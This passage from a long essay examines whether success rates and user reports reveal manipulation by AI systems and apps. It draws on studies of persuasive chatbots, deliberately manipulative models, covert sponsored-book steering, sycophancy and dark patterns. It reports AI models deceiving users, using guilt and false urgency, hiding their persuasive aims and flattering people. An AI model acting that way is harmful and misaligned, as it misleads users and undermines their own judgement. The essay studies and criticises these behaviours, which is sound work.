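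Very large changes of mind were more common when the model argued against the theories. In the first study, 16 per cent of participants who heard arguments against them moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard arguments in favour. Costello and colleagues noticed this only after the fact, so it needs testing again. But if dramatic effects were a sign of manipulation, the critic would expect the opposite pattern.

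The participants the model had misled could also change their minds again. In the first study, after a second conversation corrected the false claims, their average belief was 5.8 points lower than at the start. One participant's belief that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99, then fell to 10. The model had deceived these people, but they could still respond to evidence, so it had not controlled them in the way the third step of the critic's argument requires.

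### Persuasiveness and accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examines what makes some AI models more persuasive than others. The researchers had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people, then checked the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims.

The biggest gains in AI persuasiveness came from post-training, which adjusts a model after its initial training, and from the instructions given to the model. Knowing each person's weak points and making the model larger, which many people fear, had smaller effects. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent. These are relative gains, so a 51 per cent improvement would raise an 8-point shift in opinion to about 12 points.

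Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gains to the models' ability to find and use a great deal of information quickly. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so this was not clearly rational persuasion.

The pattern doesn't prove that the inaccurate claims persuaded people. A model that makes more claims may persuade through their number and make more mistakes as a side effect. Either way, people received more claims that looked like evidence, and those claims were less reliable. If a company reports that its chatbot has become more persuasive, that is a reason to check whether it has also become less accurate.

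### More manipulation, often with the same result

These experiments did not directly test whether telling a model to manipulate people makes it more effective. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tested this in nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The studies used Gemini 3 Pro and covered public policy, investments and health supplements.

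The researchers divided participants into three groups. The first read flip cards, which were short on-screen arguments favouring one side. The second talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as getting them to support a policy, but was instructed not to deceive them or invent facts. The third talked to a model that also had a hidden goal but was explicitly instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt, exaggerated fears and false urgency.

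Participants rated their views before and after. The researchers counted how many people who started on the other side changed sides, and how many of the rest moved at least halfway towards complete agreement. They also gave participants chances to act, for example by signing a petition, investing a bonus payment or giving up part of it to try a supplement. The researchers had invented the organisations, funds and supplements, and told participants so afterwards. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

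| Outcome | Flip cards | AI with a goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: view strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed preferred fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: preference strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: asked to see an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
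| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed preferred supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: preference strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: asked to see an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Both AI groups did reliably better than the flip cards on the first three policy outcomes, on both belief measures in finance, and on investing the bonus. In health, the model without manipulative instructions was less effective than the cards at strengthening people's preferences, and neither model reliably changed what people did.

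The last two columns matter most for the critic's argument. The instructions to manipulate made a reliable difference to only three of the twelve outcomes: strengthened preferences in finance and both measures of belief in health. On the other nine, the two models' results did not reliably differ.

In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of replies from the model with manipulative instructions contained at least one of eight manipulative cues, compared with 8.8 per cent from the other model. Yet 49 per cent of opponents changed sides after talking to the first model and 46 per cent after talking to the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A review based on success rates would have found the two models almost the same.

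Results also varied by tactic. Participants were less likely to move towards the view the model promoted when it appealed to fear or guilt, but more likely to change their beliefs when it attacked an outside group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. These are only correlations. The model may have used fear and guilt when participants were already resisting, which would make those tactics look less effective than they were.

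The cue counts are also uncertain. Another AI model did the counting, and it was right about 95 per cent of the time on clear examples but agreed with human raters on only 57 per cent of difficult ones. The health results are another reason for caution, because the instructions to manipulate raised the share of people who changed their preferred supplement from 41 to 55 per cent. Akbulut and colleagues conclude only that the frequency of manipulative cues does not consistently predict success, and that evaluators should measure the two separately.

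The results also depended on what the AI was compared with. The researchers presented the health flip cards as reviews from a focus group, and these cards changed more minds than the policy cards did. The AI may have looked weak in health partly because the health cards were so persuasive. Participants in India also often responded differently from those in Britain and the United States. An effectiveness figure therefore depends on the method, the people it was used on and the alternative it was compared with.

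### When every change of opinion counts as manipulation

Some evaluators do not separate the two measurements. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, treats "persuasion and manipulation" as a single risk. Its definition describes unfair or non-transparent influence as especially worrying, but adds that a significant shift of opinion indicates successful persuasion and manipulation.

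The report's newest tests have AI models try to change the opinions of other AI models. In one test, the success rate ranged from 82 to 99 per cent, depending on the persuading model, and any shift in the intended direction counted as success. These figures help compare how strongly models influence each other, but they don't show how often a model used unfair means, or how people would have responded. If any shift in the intended direction counted as manipulation, the conversations that talked people out of conspiracy theories would count, and so would version A's accurate pension projection if it worked.

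The choice of measure also affects the remedy. Liu and colleagues trained models to keep their positions under pressure, and reduced the average shift in one model's opinions by 62 per cent. This could protect the model from a manipulator. But a model that ignored good evidence would also score well on a test that rewards small shifts, so the score alone doesn't distinguish resistance to manipulation from stubbornness.

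### Systems that keep whatever works

The experimenters decided which models would manipulate. Many commercial systems are not instructed to manipulate, because software tries out different designs and keeps the ones that get results.

Susser (2019), in *Invisible Influence*, illustrates choice architecture with a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level. Unlike a cafeteria, a website can rearrange its options for each visitor, and again on each visit. Susser calls this an adaptive choice architecture.

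One of his examples, taken from the legal scholar Ryan Calo and the sociologist Alex Rosenblat, is a change to Uber's driver app. The app once showed drivers a coloured map of high-demand areas and the exact extra pay in each. In October 2015, Uber kept the colours but removed the figures. Drivers who had learned to follow the colours could now drive to a red area without knowing what they would earn. People at Uber made that change, but software could have made it without anybody having the idea, by testing maps with and without figures and keeping whichever moved more drivers.

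An A/B test is the simplest form of this process. A company shows two versions of something to separate, random groups of users and keeps the version that performs better. Suppose the makers of the savings app test two messages on users who have each saved 12,000 euros. Of every ten people their age, nine have saved 10,000 euros and one has saved 310,000, so the average is 40,000.

- **Message 1:** "Nine in ten people your age have saved 10,000 euros."
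- **Message 2:** "People your age have saved 40,000 euros on average."

Both messages are true, but the second misleads users who are ahead of nine in ten people their age into thinking they are far behind. The writer did not notice this and thought an average would be easier to read.

The app sends each message to 2,000 users. After Message 1, 1,000 (50 per cent) increase their savings, compared with 1,080 (54 per cent) after Message 2. Chance would not usually produce a gap of four percentage points in groups of this size, so the software sends Message 2 to everyone from then on. If the app has 100,000 such users, the misleading message will lead about 4,000 more of them to increase their savings than the accurate one would have.

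Nobody at the company wanted to mislead anyone, and the software cannot want anything. But the misleading message won the test because it got more people to save, probably by misleading them. Nobody could tell this from the success rate, because a rise from 50 to 54 per cent looks like an ordinary improvement. If the company runs a new test every week and misleading messages often have a small advantage, the app could become thoroughly misleading without anyone deciding that it should.

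Training an AI model on people's reactions can have the same effect. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer they rate highly. If a rater cannot tell that a reassuring answer is false and prefers it to an accurate one, the training rewards the falsehood. Bengio and colleagues report evidence that such methods may reward models for manipulating users, and that products optimised for engagement can reinforce harmful beliefs or make people psychologically dependent.

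They also cite experiments in which researchers trained models on whether users had been convinced, which made the models more persuasive. In one of these, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accuracy fell, as the A/B example would lead us to expect, because the training selected for persuasion. Bengio and colleagues warn that the obvious remedy, rewarding true statements, can backfire by teaching a model forms of deception that are harder to detect.

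### Manipulation without a manipulator

Whether Message 2 counts as manipulation depends on how much intention manipulation requires. Several definitions require a lot. Noggle's 1996 definition, for instance, requires an attempt to lead someone astray, and the app's makers were not trying to do that.

Marcia Baron thinks this demands too much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that people can manipulate if they aim to get someone to do what they want and are reckless about how they do it, even if they are unaware of having that aim. Kate Manne supports a similar view with the example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives she thinks neglect her. The presents seem designed to make the relatives feel guilty, although Joan does not consciously intend this. Manne adds that people can behave manipulatively even while consciously intending not to.

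One may deny that Joan manipulates anybody. But small children can also be manipulative before they are capable of complicated plans, so there is some reason to drop the requirement of a conscious intention to lead someone astray. Joan and the children still have minds, however, and the software that chose Message 2 has none. Philosophers have proposed several ways to deal with such cases:

- **No intention needed:** the software manipulates users, because manipulation requires no state of mind.
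- **Intention needed:** the software does not manipulate anyone, however harmful its influence may be.
- **A looser sense:** Pepp and colleagues hold that technology can manipulate in a looser sense than people do, and Sven Nyholm calls its influence "manipulation-like".
- **Lack of concern:** on Klenk's view, a technology manipulates to the extent that its operation shows no concern for whether it reveals reasons to people.
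- **Careless design:** the software is manipulative because its designers did not take enough care to prevent it from influencing people in manipulative ways.

The first proposal seems too broad. Fog can make a driver misjudge the distance to the next car, but nobody would say that the fog manipulates the driver. Defenders of the proposal could answer that the misleading message is there because it changes what people do, whereas the fog would be there even if it caused no crashes. This difference explains why an optimised app looks much more like a manipulator than the weather does, even if nobody planned the result.

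The second proposal preserves the ordinary meaning of "manipulation" but makes it easy to avoid responsibility. A company that wanted to mislead its customers could let software find the misleading messages and avoid looking at them. The third proposal avoids this problem by keeping a critical label for the software, but calling an influence "manipulation-like" does not settle who should have prevented it.

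The proposal about careless design does address responsibility, though "careless" can cover two different faults. Designers are negligent if they fail to notice a risk they should have noticed, and reckless if they know about the risk and go ahead anyway. The makers of the savings app were arguably negligent when they let software choose between messages without checking whether the chosen message was misleading. If a user complains about the average and they keep sending it because it performs well, they become reckless, and on Baron's view they are now manipulating people.

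Large companies complicate this because designers, programmers and managers may each control only a small part of the system. The person who wrote Message 2, for example, never saw the test, and whoever set it up may never have read the message. Susser calls this the problem of many hands. He holds that it doesn't excuse the team, but that in practice it may leave nobody feeling responsible for the result.

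Which proposal is right makes little difference to users, who have the same false impression of their savings whether somebody planned it or overlooked it, or the software selected it. A reviewer can first establish how the message affects people, then ask separately who knew or should have known.

### What a success rate is evidence of

Effectiveness is good evidence that a system makes a difference, if there was a fair comparison group. It also indicates how much is at stake. If the savings app has a million users, it changes the behaviour of about 500,000 of them, and any fault in its method could affect many people. This is a reason to examine an effective system more carefully than an ineffective one, even if it is no more likely to be manipulative.

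A success rate is poor evidence about the method used. Evidence favours one explanation over another only if it would be more likely under the first. In the conspiracy experiments, a mostly accurate model and one that made many false claims were roughly equally likely to produce a shift of about 12 points, so a shift of that size is little evidence of which model produced it.

Comparing versions of a system can show more, if the versions differ in only one respect. Removing the counterevidence from the conversations about conspiracy theories eliminated their effect, which is strong evidence that the facts had caused it. The makers of version D, which sends messages when users seem anxious, could run a similar test by sending the same messages at random times. If the share of users who save then fell from 80% to 45%, the timing would account for 35 percentage points of the app's 50-point effect,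 and feeling anxious at a particular moment is not a reason to save for retirement.

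## What the absence of felt pressure shows

The second step of the defender's argument is that the system's users report no pressure. In the savings app's survey, 95 in 100 users said they felt none. Even if all of them answered honestly, their reasons could differ. Perhaps nothing pushed them, or something did and they failed to notice, or they noticed and didn't mind.

Many companies ask customers whether they are satisfied or trust the product, but not whether they felt pressured, which is a separate question. Someone with a strict running coach may feel pushed and still be delighted with the results. A customer who misreads a price may regret the purchase later without having felt any pressure to buy.

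### Shoppers who did not notice the steering

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested whether people can tell when a shopping assistant is steering them. They asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose one book, which the participants expected to receive. Software randomly marked a fifth of the books on display as sponsored, so those books were on average no better or worse than the others. Each participant used one of five versions of the shop:

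- **Search:** a search engine listed sponsored books first.
- **Chat with placement:** an AI model showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally.
- **Chat with persuasion:** the model had instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books.
- **Chat with disclosed persuasion:** the model had the same instructions, but participants read a warning that it would promote some books, and those books carried a "Sponsored" label.
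- **Chat with concealed persuasion:** the model had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotion. Those who said they had were also asked to name the books they thought the system favoured. Their detection score was the share of those books that were sponsored, and anyone who had noticed nothing scored zero.

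| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat with placement | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat with disclosed persuasion | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time. Putting sponsored books first made little difference, whereas telling the model to persuade people nearly tripled the rate at which they chose those books compared with search. Only 22.3 per cent of the people it tried to persuade noticed any bias, and this fell to 14.6 per cent when the model concealed its purpose. Most of those who noticed could also tell which books the model was promoting.

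The savings app calculation also applies to these figures. The persuasive chat changed the choices of at least 38.8 in every 100 people compared with search. At most 22.3 of those 38.8 could have noticed any bias, so at least 16 in every 100 people chose differently without noticing any.

The model's methods help explain why. It praised the sponsored books and attached caveats to the others or described them in a few flat words. Shoppers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model had hedged about the alternatives, though this is only a correlation. A shopper who reads a dull description of a novel cannot tell that the model would have written a lively one if the novel had been sponsored.

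The share of people who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and the labels, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people took the label as a fact about the book and did not realise it also gave them a reason to distrust the model's arguments.

The survey questions were about bias, not pressure, so the experiment does not directly measure felt pressure. But people who noticed no steering had little reason to complain of pressure. Participants in every chat version, including those the model was secretly trying to persuade, were also more satisfied with the experience than those who used search.

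People can also become more resistant to an influence without reporting more awareness of it. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with an AI that sometimes flattered them, favoured a brand or used other manipulative methods. Participants could flag such behaviour, but 80 per cent never did. Short warnings at the moment it occurred lowered the share of steered recommendations that people followed from 71.7 to 53.7 per cent, but did not reliably increase how much manipulation people said they had been aware of.

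### Asking a different question

People's reports also depend on the question they are asked. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 American investors to rank the shares of three unnamed drug companies, discuss them with an AI model that openly argued for a particular ranking, and then rank them again. For half the participants, the model fitted its arguments to their age, income, occupation and values, without changing its evidence or its recommendation. In this group, 59.2 per cent changed their ranking, compared with 35.0 per cent of the other participants, and the group moved further towards the model's ranking.

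The tailored arguments made no reliable difference to seven ratings of the model, including its likeability, its trustworthiness and the correctness of its advice. But when asked how much the model had influenced them, people who heard tailored arguments gave an average rating of 5.20 out of 7, compared with 4.46 among the others. A company that asked only the other seven questions would have missed an effect that users reported when asked about it directly.

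People can feel influenced without feeling pressed, and tailoring an argument can be fair. A 30-year-old has longer to recover from a fall in share prices than a 64-year-old, so an adviser has good reason to mention a client's age. Rahman and colleagues found that tailoring changed how people ranked the shares, but they detected no change in how likely people said they were to invest in them.

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared what people said had helped them with what had changed their minds. They showed 278 people four products from Amazon. Participants rated each product after reading its description, then again after reading an AI summary of customer reviews and after reading a set of the reviews, in either order. They also ranked the three sources by helpfulness.

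In about two-thirds of cases, people correctly judged whether the summary or the reviews had influenced them more. In about 28 per cent, they ranked the summary below the reviews even though the summary had influenced them more. They made the opposite mistake, giving the summary too much credit, in only about 5 per cent.

Some of these may not be mistakes, because a person can be swayed by the first thing they read and still be right that it was less helpful than what came later. The ranking was also relative, so someone who put the summary last may still have found it useful. Wang and colleagues did not plan this comparison in advance and treat it as exploratory. Still, people who say they rely on human reviewers may be sincere but leave out part of what changed their minds.

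### Influence that people enjoy

People sometimes notice nothing wrong because the influence is pleasant. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users or flatter them too much. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives, such as a time they had excluded someone. Some talked to a model told to treat their conduct as justified, and others to a model told to treat it as unjustified.

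People who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also thought its answers were better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. They called it objective or fair about as often as the other group said the same of their critical model.

The second model had to find fault with everybody, so the experiment does not show how people would have rated flattery against balanced advice. Also, nobody knew who was really to blame in these private conflicts. But Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern in another experiment, in which 804 people imagined being the person whom online readers had already blamed in a dispute. Flattery made participants surer that this person was right.

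A survey of users can mislead, because they may dislike an honest influence and enjoy one that leaves them with a worse understanding of their own lives. For example, an adviser who tells people unwelcome truths may score lower than one who flatters them.

### Mild and aggressive dark patterns

A dark pattern is an interface design that gets users to do what they would not choose if informed and unhindered. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, examined whether such designs work and how people react to them. In a talk with the same title, Strahilevitz (2022) gives the main results of their experiments on large samples of American adults.

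In the first experiment, participants answered questions about privacy and were then told, falsely, that the researchers had signed them up for a data protection plan. The plan would be free at first and then cost a monthly fee. One group could accept or decline the plan without any dark pattern.

A second group saw a mild dark pattern, with buttons marked "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options". To decline, they had to choose "Other options" and then a statement that they did not want to protect their data or credit history. A third group saw the same two screens, followed by up to three screens of information with countdown timers. They were finally asked whether they really wanted to decline, and anyone who answered "No, cancel" had accepted the plan.

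| | No dark pattern | Mild | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the plan | 11% | 26% | 42% |
| Accepted, counting people who quit as refusing | 11% | 25% | 37% |
| Average mood (higher is worse) | 2.96 | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Expressed anger | 5.7% | 6.1% | 12.8% |
| Felt free to refuse (7 is perfectly free) | 6.2 | 5.8 | 4.7 |

The mild design more than doubled the number of people who accepted and hardly affected their mood. People felt slightly less free to refuse, but their average rating of 5.8 out of 7 would still look good in a company's report. The aggressive design increased acceptance further, but it also made people angrier, and 11.1 per cent quit the survey, compared with 1.5 per cent under the mild design.

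The people in a worse mood were those who had declined the plan. Those who accepted it under the aggressive design were no more irritated than those who accepted it without any dark pattern. A company that surveyed only its customers would therefore have missed the irritation. The savings app's survey could have the same flaw if it left out people who had deleted the app.

A second experiment, with 3,777 people, tested other designs. Some participants saw the price only in small grey print at the bottom of the page, and others read that just three trial memberships were left. Both groups were in a better mood than people who saw a plain offer, perhaps because they thought they had found a bargain.

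Half the participants also answered a confusing question, "Would you prefer not to decline this free data protection and credit history monitoring?" A third said yes, which counted as accepting the plan, but only half of them realised they had accepted it. The other half could hardly have reported feeling pressed into a decision they did not know they had made.

### Why unnoticed methods survive

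Psychologists use the term "reactance" for the urge to resist felt pressure. According to Jack Brehm's 1966 theory, people who think someone is taking away a freedom are motivated to get it back. They may do the forbidden thing, want it more, or turn against whoever has forbidden it. The motorists who disconnected their seat-belt interlocks in the 1970s behaved much as the theory predicts.

Reactance protects people only against pressure they perceive. It also loses designers customers and brings complaints. A designer can avoid it by giving people more freedom or by making the restriction harder to notice. Either change improves survey results, so a designer who looks only at success and satisfaction may not know which has happened.

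Suppose the makers of the savings app test 100 designs, of which 50 are accurate and 50 misleading. Thirty of the misleading designs and ten of the accurate ones greatly increase saving. The makers keep these 40 and then drop any that users complain about, which removes 15 misleading designs and one accurate one. Of the 24 designs left, 15 are misleading.

The complaints reduced the share of misleading designs from 75 to about 63 per cent. But the 15 misleading designs that remained are the ones whose users noticed nothing, so asking those users again would not remove them. The numbers are invented, and the result depends on misleading designs succeeding more often than other designs. They may not always do so, since Akbulut and colleagues found that telling a model to manipulate people often made no reliable difference to its success.

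A real company that wanted sign-ups without irritating people would prefer the mild dark pattern to the aggressive one. In the bookshop experiment, concealing the model's purpose reduced sponsored choices by a third, but fewer people noticed, and a shop that feared complaints might accept that trade-off. Cheng and colleagues warn that training AI models on users' immediate satisfaction may encourage flattery in the same way, even if nobody intends it.

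A lack of complaints is weaker evidence that a system is honest when its makers have already used complaints to choose the design. If they have spent years removing whatever users object to, a reviewer should expect few complaints in a survey whether or not the system is honest. The same result is more informative when the makers have never measured felt pressure.

### Walden Two

The behavioural psychologist B. F. Skinner imagined an extreme version of this in his novel *Walden Two* (1948). About a thousand people live in a rural community whose founder, Frazier, has planned their upbringing scientifically. Small children receive lollipops coated in powdered sugar, so that a single lick shows, and may eat them in the afternoon only if they have not licked them before then. They learn to put the lollipops out of sight and think about something else. As adults they work about four hours a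 day and seldom quarrel.

Frazier says that people under this kind of control follow a stricter code than before and "nevertheless feel free". The community rarely has to stop them from doing what they want, because it has shaped what they want. The philosopher Robert Kane calls this covert nonconstraining control. Locke's man in the locked room also feels free, but his confinement did not shape his wishes.

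The novel describes a coherent possibility, which is enough to show that people can feel free while being controlled, even though it is no evidence that anyone could build such a community. To infer that people are free from control because they feel free, the defender must add the premise that nobody has arranged for them to feel that way.

Skinner uses his character Frazier to answer readers who found this sinister. Like Buss and Frankfurt in the debate about nudges, Frazier argues that unplanned influences shape everyone's desires anyway, and he adds that the results are often bad. Frazier is right that nobody chooses their first desires.

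Influences differ in whether people can later question them. Parents who teach a child to save usually also teach the child to count and argue, and the child may one day use those skills to show that the parents were wrong about money. In Walden Two, a small board of Planners runs the community, and the ordinary members do not elect them. Members may leave, but the Planners influence whether they ever want to.

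### Preferences that adapt

People's wishes can also adjust to their circumstances without anyone planning it. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and concludes that they are sour. The fox's wish for the grapes fades because it cannot have them, without the fox choosing to give it up. Elster calls the result an adaptive preference.

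In a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, nearly half the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health. Hardly any of the widows did, although they were an especially deprived group. The economist Amartya Sen's explanation is that people who have long had little may stop seeing their condition as something to complain about.

Something similar could happen to users of version C if its makers removed the last way to turn off saving. Some users would discover this, grumble, and then decide they had never really wanted the money back. A survey a year later might find them content, which would seem to excuse the restriction, but the restriction would have partly caused their contentment.

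Not every such change is suspect. Someone who moves reluctantly from a city to a village may find that they like the quiet. Restoring the lost option can help distinguish learning from resignation. A villager who has come to like the quiet would turn down a job in the city, but the fox would probably eat the grapes if it could reach them. The makers of version C could put the switch back and see how many people used it.

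### Endorsing an influence afterwards

Asking people whether they approve of an influence after it has worked is a stricter test than asking whether they felt pressed. In a 1972 essay, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin defended parents' restrictions on their children partly by appeal to "future-oriented consent", the parents' bet that the child will later recognise that the restrictions were wise. Applied generally, this idea makes an influence acceptable if the person endorses it afterwards.

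The proposal is attractive because it leaves the judgement to the person affected, who by then knows how things turned out. A user of version B who finds 12,000 euros in their account may be grateful that the app preselected saving.

The standard objection is that the test is circular. If the influence produced the endorsement, the endorsement is not independent evidence that the influence was acceptable. The test would even favour the most thorough influences, such as the conditioning in Walden Two, because people would be more likely to approve of a system that had changed all their values than one that had changed a single decision.

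Circularity also affects ordinary products. Suppose the savings app preselects a contribution of 5 per cent of income for some users and 10 per cent for others. A year later, most people in both groups have got used to their contribution and say it was about right. Both defaults pass the test, but the makers cannot use the result to choose between them, because each group's answer reflects the default it received.

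One natural fix is to tell people everything about how the influence worked before asking them about it. The philosopher John Christman proposed a test of this kind for desires in 1991. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if they would not have resisted its development had they paid attention to that process, and if nothing prevented them from reflecting properly.

Salvi and colleagues ran something close to the repaired test. After the shopping task, participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no reliable difference between the five versions. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored, and let everyone choose again.

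In the search version, the share who kept the book hardly changed, but it fell by 3.2 percentage points in the chat with placement and by about 5 points in each of the three persuasive chats. About a third had kept their books at first, so 5 points is roughly one in seven of them. Salvi and colleagues interpret the drop as reactance. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the warning and the labels, so they seem to have learned something from the explanation afterwards that they had not learned from the labels.

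Most people who had kept their book still wanted it after learning the truth, so the researchers conclude that the model had created genuine conviction. They may be right, but sponsorship was random, so the promoted books were about as good as the rest, and people steered towards them had no special reason to give them up. If a publisher had paid to promote its worst novels, more readers might have taken the dollar.

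A participant could also keep the book without approving of how the model got them to choose it, just as someone may like a coat but resent the lie that sold it. To apply the endorsement test properly, the researchers would have had to ask participants whether they were glad to have the book and whether they accepted the model's method.

Telling people about an influence can greatly reduce its effect if the explanation is specific and comes early enough. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask for advice from an AI model with a harmful hidden aim. Some of them used an interface that named the model's manipulative tactics during the conversation, highlighted the wording and explained the hidden incentives. Their beliefs shifted 78 per cent less towards the model's aim than the beliefs of people who did not use it. A "Sponsored" label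 discloses much less, which may be one reason it helped the book buyers so little.

Even full disclosure may come too late, because the person who receives it has already changed. Frazier could show the inhabitants of Walden Two his whole plan, but they would judge it by the values he had given them. Christman's second condition is meant to exclude such cases. But to apply it, we must already know which kinds of upbringing leave people able to reflect properly, and that is close to the question the endorsement test was supposed to answer.

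An explanation also influences the people who hear it, as Blumenthal-Barby's two accounts of the surgeon's wording suggest. Some of the readers who gave up their books may have been reacting to the news that they had been in a study of AI persuasion. Sometimes nobody can give a full explanation. The makers of version D could tell users that the app sends messages when they seem anxious, but the learning system may have found a message that works for reasons the makers do not know.

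These problems make users' approval of a system less reliable as evidence than their disapproval. A system that changes people may well lead them to approve of it, but it has no similar tendency to make them reject it. If many users object once they know how a system worked, even though it had every opportunity to influence them in its favour, that is strong evidence that something was wrong with it.

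### Why users' reports still matter

It would still be a mistake to ignore what users say, partly because their reports do carry information. In the study of product reviews, people correctly identified which source had influenced them more in about two-thirds of cases. Investors who heard tailored arguments were more influenced and also felt more influenced. People who had to get past more obstacles to refuse the data protection plan felt less free to refuse it.

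Users also know things about their own aims that a reviewer does not. For example, a woman who has tried to save for ten years might know that she acts only when she is worried, and choose version D because its messages reach her at those moments. A reviewer who sees only the timing may conclude that the app exploits her anxiety, when she chose that timing to help herself save.

The sceptic's position can also become impossible to test. If the sceptic takes complaints as evidence that a system manipulates its users, and contentment as evidence that it does so successfully, nothing users say can count in the system's favour. To avoid this, the sceptic needs evidence that does not depend on how users feel, such as a false statement, a hidden price or a button that does not do what its label says.

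Overriding people's own accounts can also be disrespectful. The philosopher Uma Narayan criticises outsiders who regard women in traditional communities as "dupes of patriarchy". She describes veiled women in a Sufi community in Delhi who complained about some of the burdens of veiling but also valued the standing it gave them. They had few options, but they had thought about them. An outsider who dismissed their view as an adaptive preference would be treating them as unable to judge their own lives, which is much what people accuse manipulators of doing.

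A reviewer who doubts a user's contentment can tell her what she may not know about the app and ask whether she still wants to use it. If the woman who chose version D learns exactly how it times its messages and still wants them, the reviewer has little reason to say that the app wrongs her. But her consent does not cover other users, who may have installed the app for its low fees without knowing that it would watch for signs of anxiety.

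## When each kind of influence is permissible

The fifth step of the defender's argument is that persuasion is legitimate. Critics often assume that coercion and manipulation are not. If both assumptions were right, a reviewer would only need to work out which kind of influence a system exerts.

### Good reasons in bad circumstances

Even persuasion that works only by giving reasons can be wrong because of its end. A bookkeeper might use accurate figures to show a colleague that the auditors never look at one of the firm's accounts, leading the colleague to conclude that it would be safe to steal from it. The reasons are true and relevant, and the colleague weighs them, but the bookkeeper offers them to encourage theft.

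Persuasion can also be wrong because of its setting. A surgeon may have a sound case for a second procedure but should not make it to a patient already waiting for the anaesthetic. Technology makes bad settings more common because, as Jacobs notes, it can reach people in the bedroom or bathroom, where they would not let a human persuader in.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who keeps offering rational arguments to a person who has every right to decide alone and has made it clear that the arguments are unwelcome. This is too much influence, though it does not seem to be manipulation. A human would probably give up eventually, but Jacobs notes that computers do not get tired or discouraged. Version A of the savings app could keep sending its accurate pension projection five times a day to a user who had asked it to stop.

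Even a welcome discussion can be manipulative. Breakey (2023) imagines Anna, who argues with Bob for a conclusion she believes is true but keeps quiet about certain facts because she thinks they would lead him into error. Breakey calls this rational manipulation, although all the reasons she gives are accurate and relevant. Anna has left out facts that Bob might have wanted to judge for himself, so it isn't enough for her to reply that everybody has to leave something out. The makers of version A would do the same if they expected users to panic and so hid the year in which the pension fund lost a third of its value. Even if they were right about the panic, users who found out later could reasonably complain.

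The defender could weaken the fifth step to claim only that persuasion is legitimate if nothing is wrong with its goal, setting, persistence or choice of facts. That is plausible, but a survey about felt pressure would probably detect only some of these faults. For example, the colleague who decides to steal may not have felt pushed.

### Coercion for a public purpose

Brey accepts coercive technology only if it serves a good that outweighs the loss of freedom, gentler methods have failed, and it does not violate basic freedom rights. People must also have chosen it democratically, by a procedure like the one for making a law. This means considering alternatives, hearing those with different interests, and explaining what the device does clearly enough for people without technical training to debate it.

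The condition about basic rights limits what a majority can decide. One of Brey's examples is a car that starts only if a camera detects that the driver is a man. Such cars would be wrong even if a large majority voted for them.

Deciding which rights are basic is difficult. The motorists who went to court over the seat-belt interlock, for example, believed that it violated their civil liberties. Brey mentions freedom of movement, speech and assembly, and describes basic rights as those people need to carry out their life plans. By that standard, driving without a belt is probably not a basic right, because hardly anyone's plans depend on it. A navigation system that closed parts of a town to drivers whenever the city government liked would be much harder to defend.

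Brey's conditions also explain why a state may do some things that a company may not. Many countries make workers pay into a pension and punish employers who don't deduct the money. This is coercive, but voters can debate the policy and elect a government that will end it. In version C, users have to go through six screens to switch saving off. If its makers removed the switch altogether, users might end up with equally good pensions, but the company would have imposed saving on them without anyone's authority.

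Courts also coerce people with some justification. Ligthart and colleagues describe an ankle bracelet that a court might force an offender to wear. It measures alcohol in the wearer's sweat every thirty minutes and can report the results to a probation officer. Ligthart and colleagues distinguish infringing a right from violating it. Prison infringes a person's right to freedom of movement, but it violates that right only if the justification is inadequate.

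### A phone that locks at night

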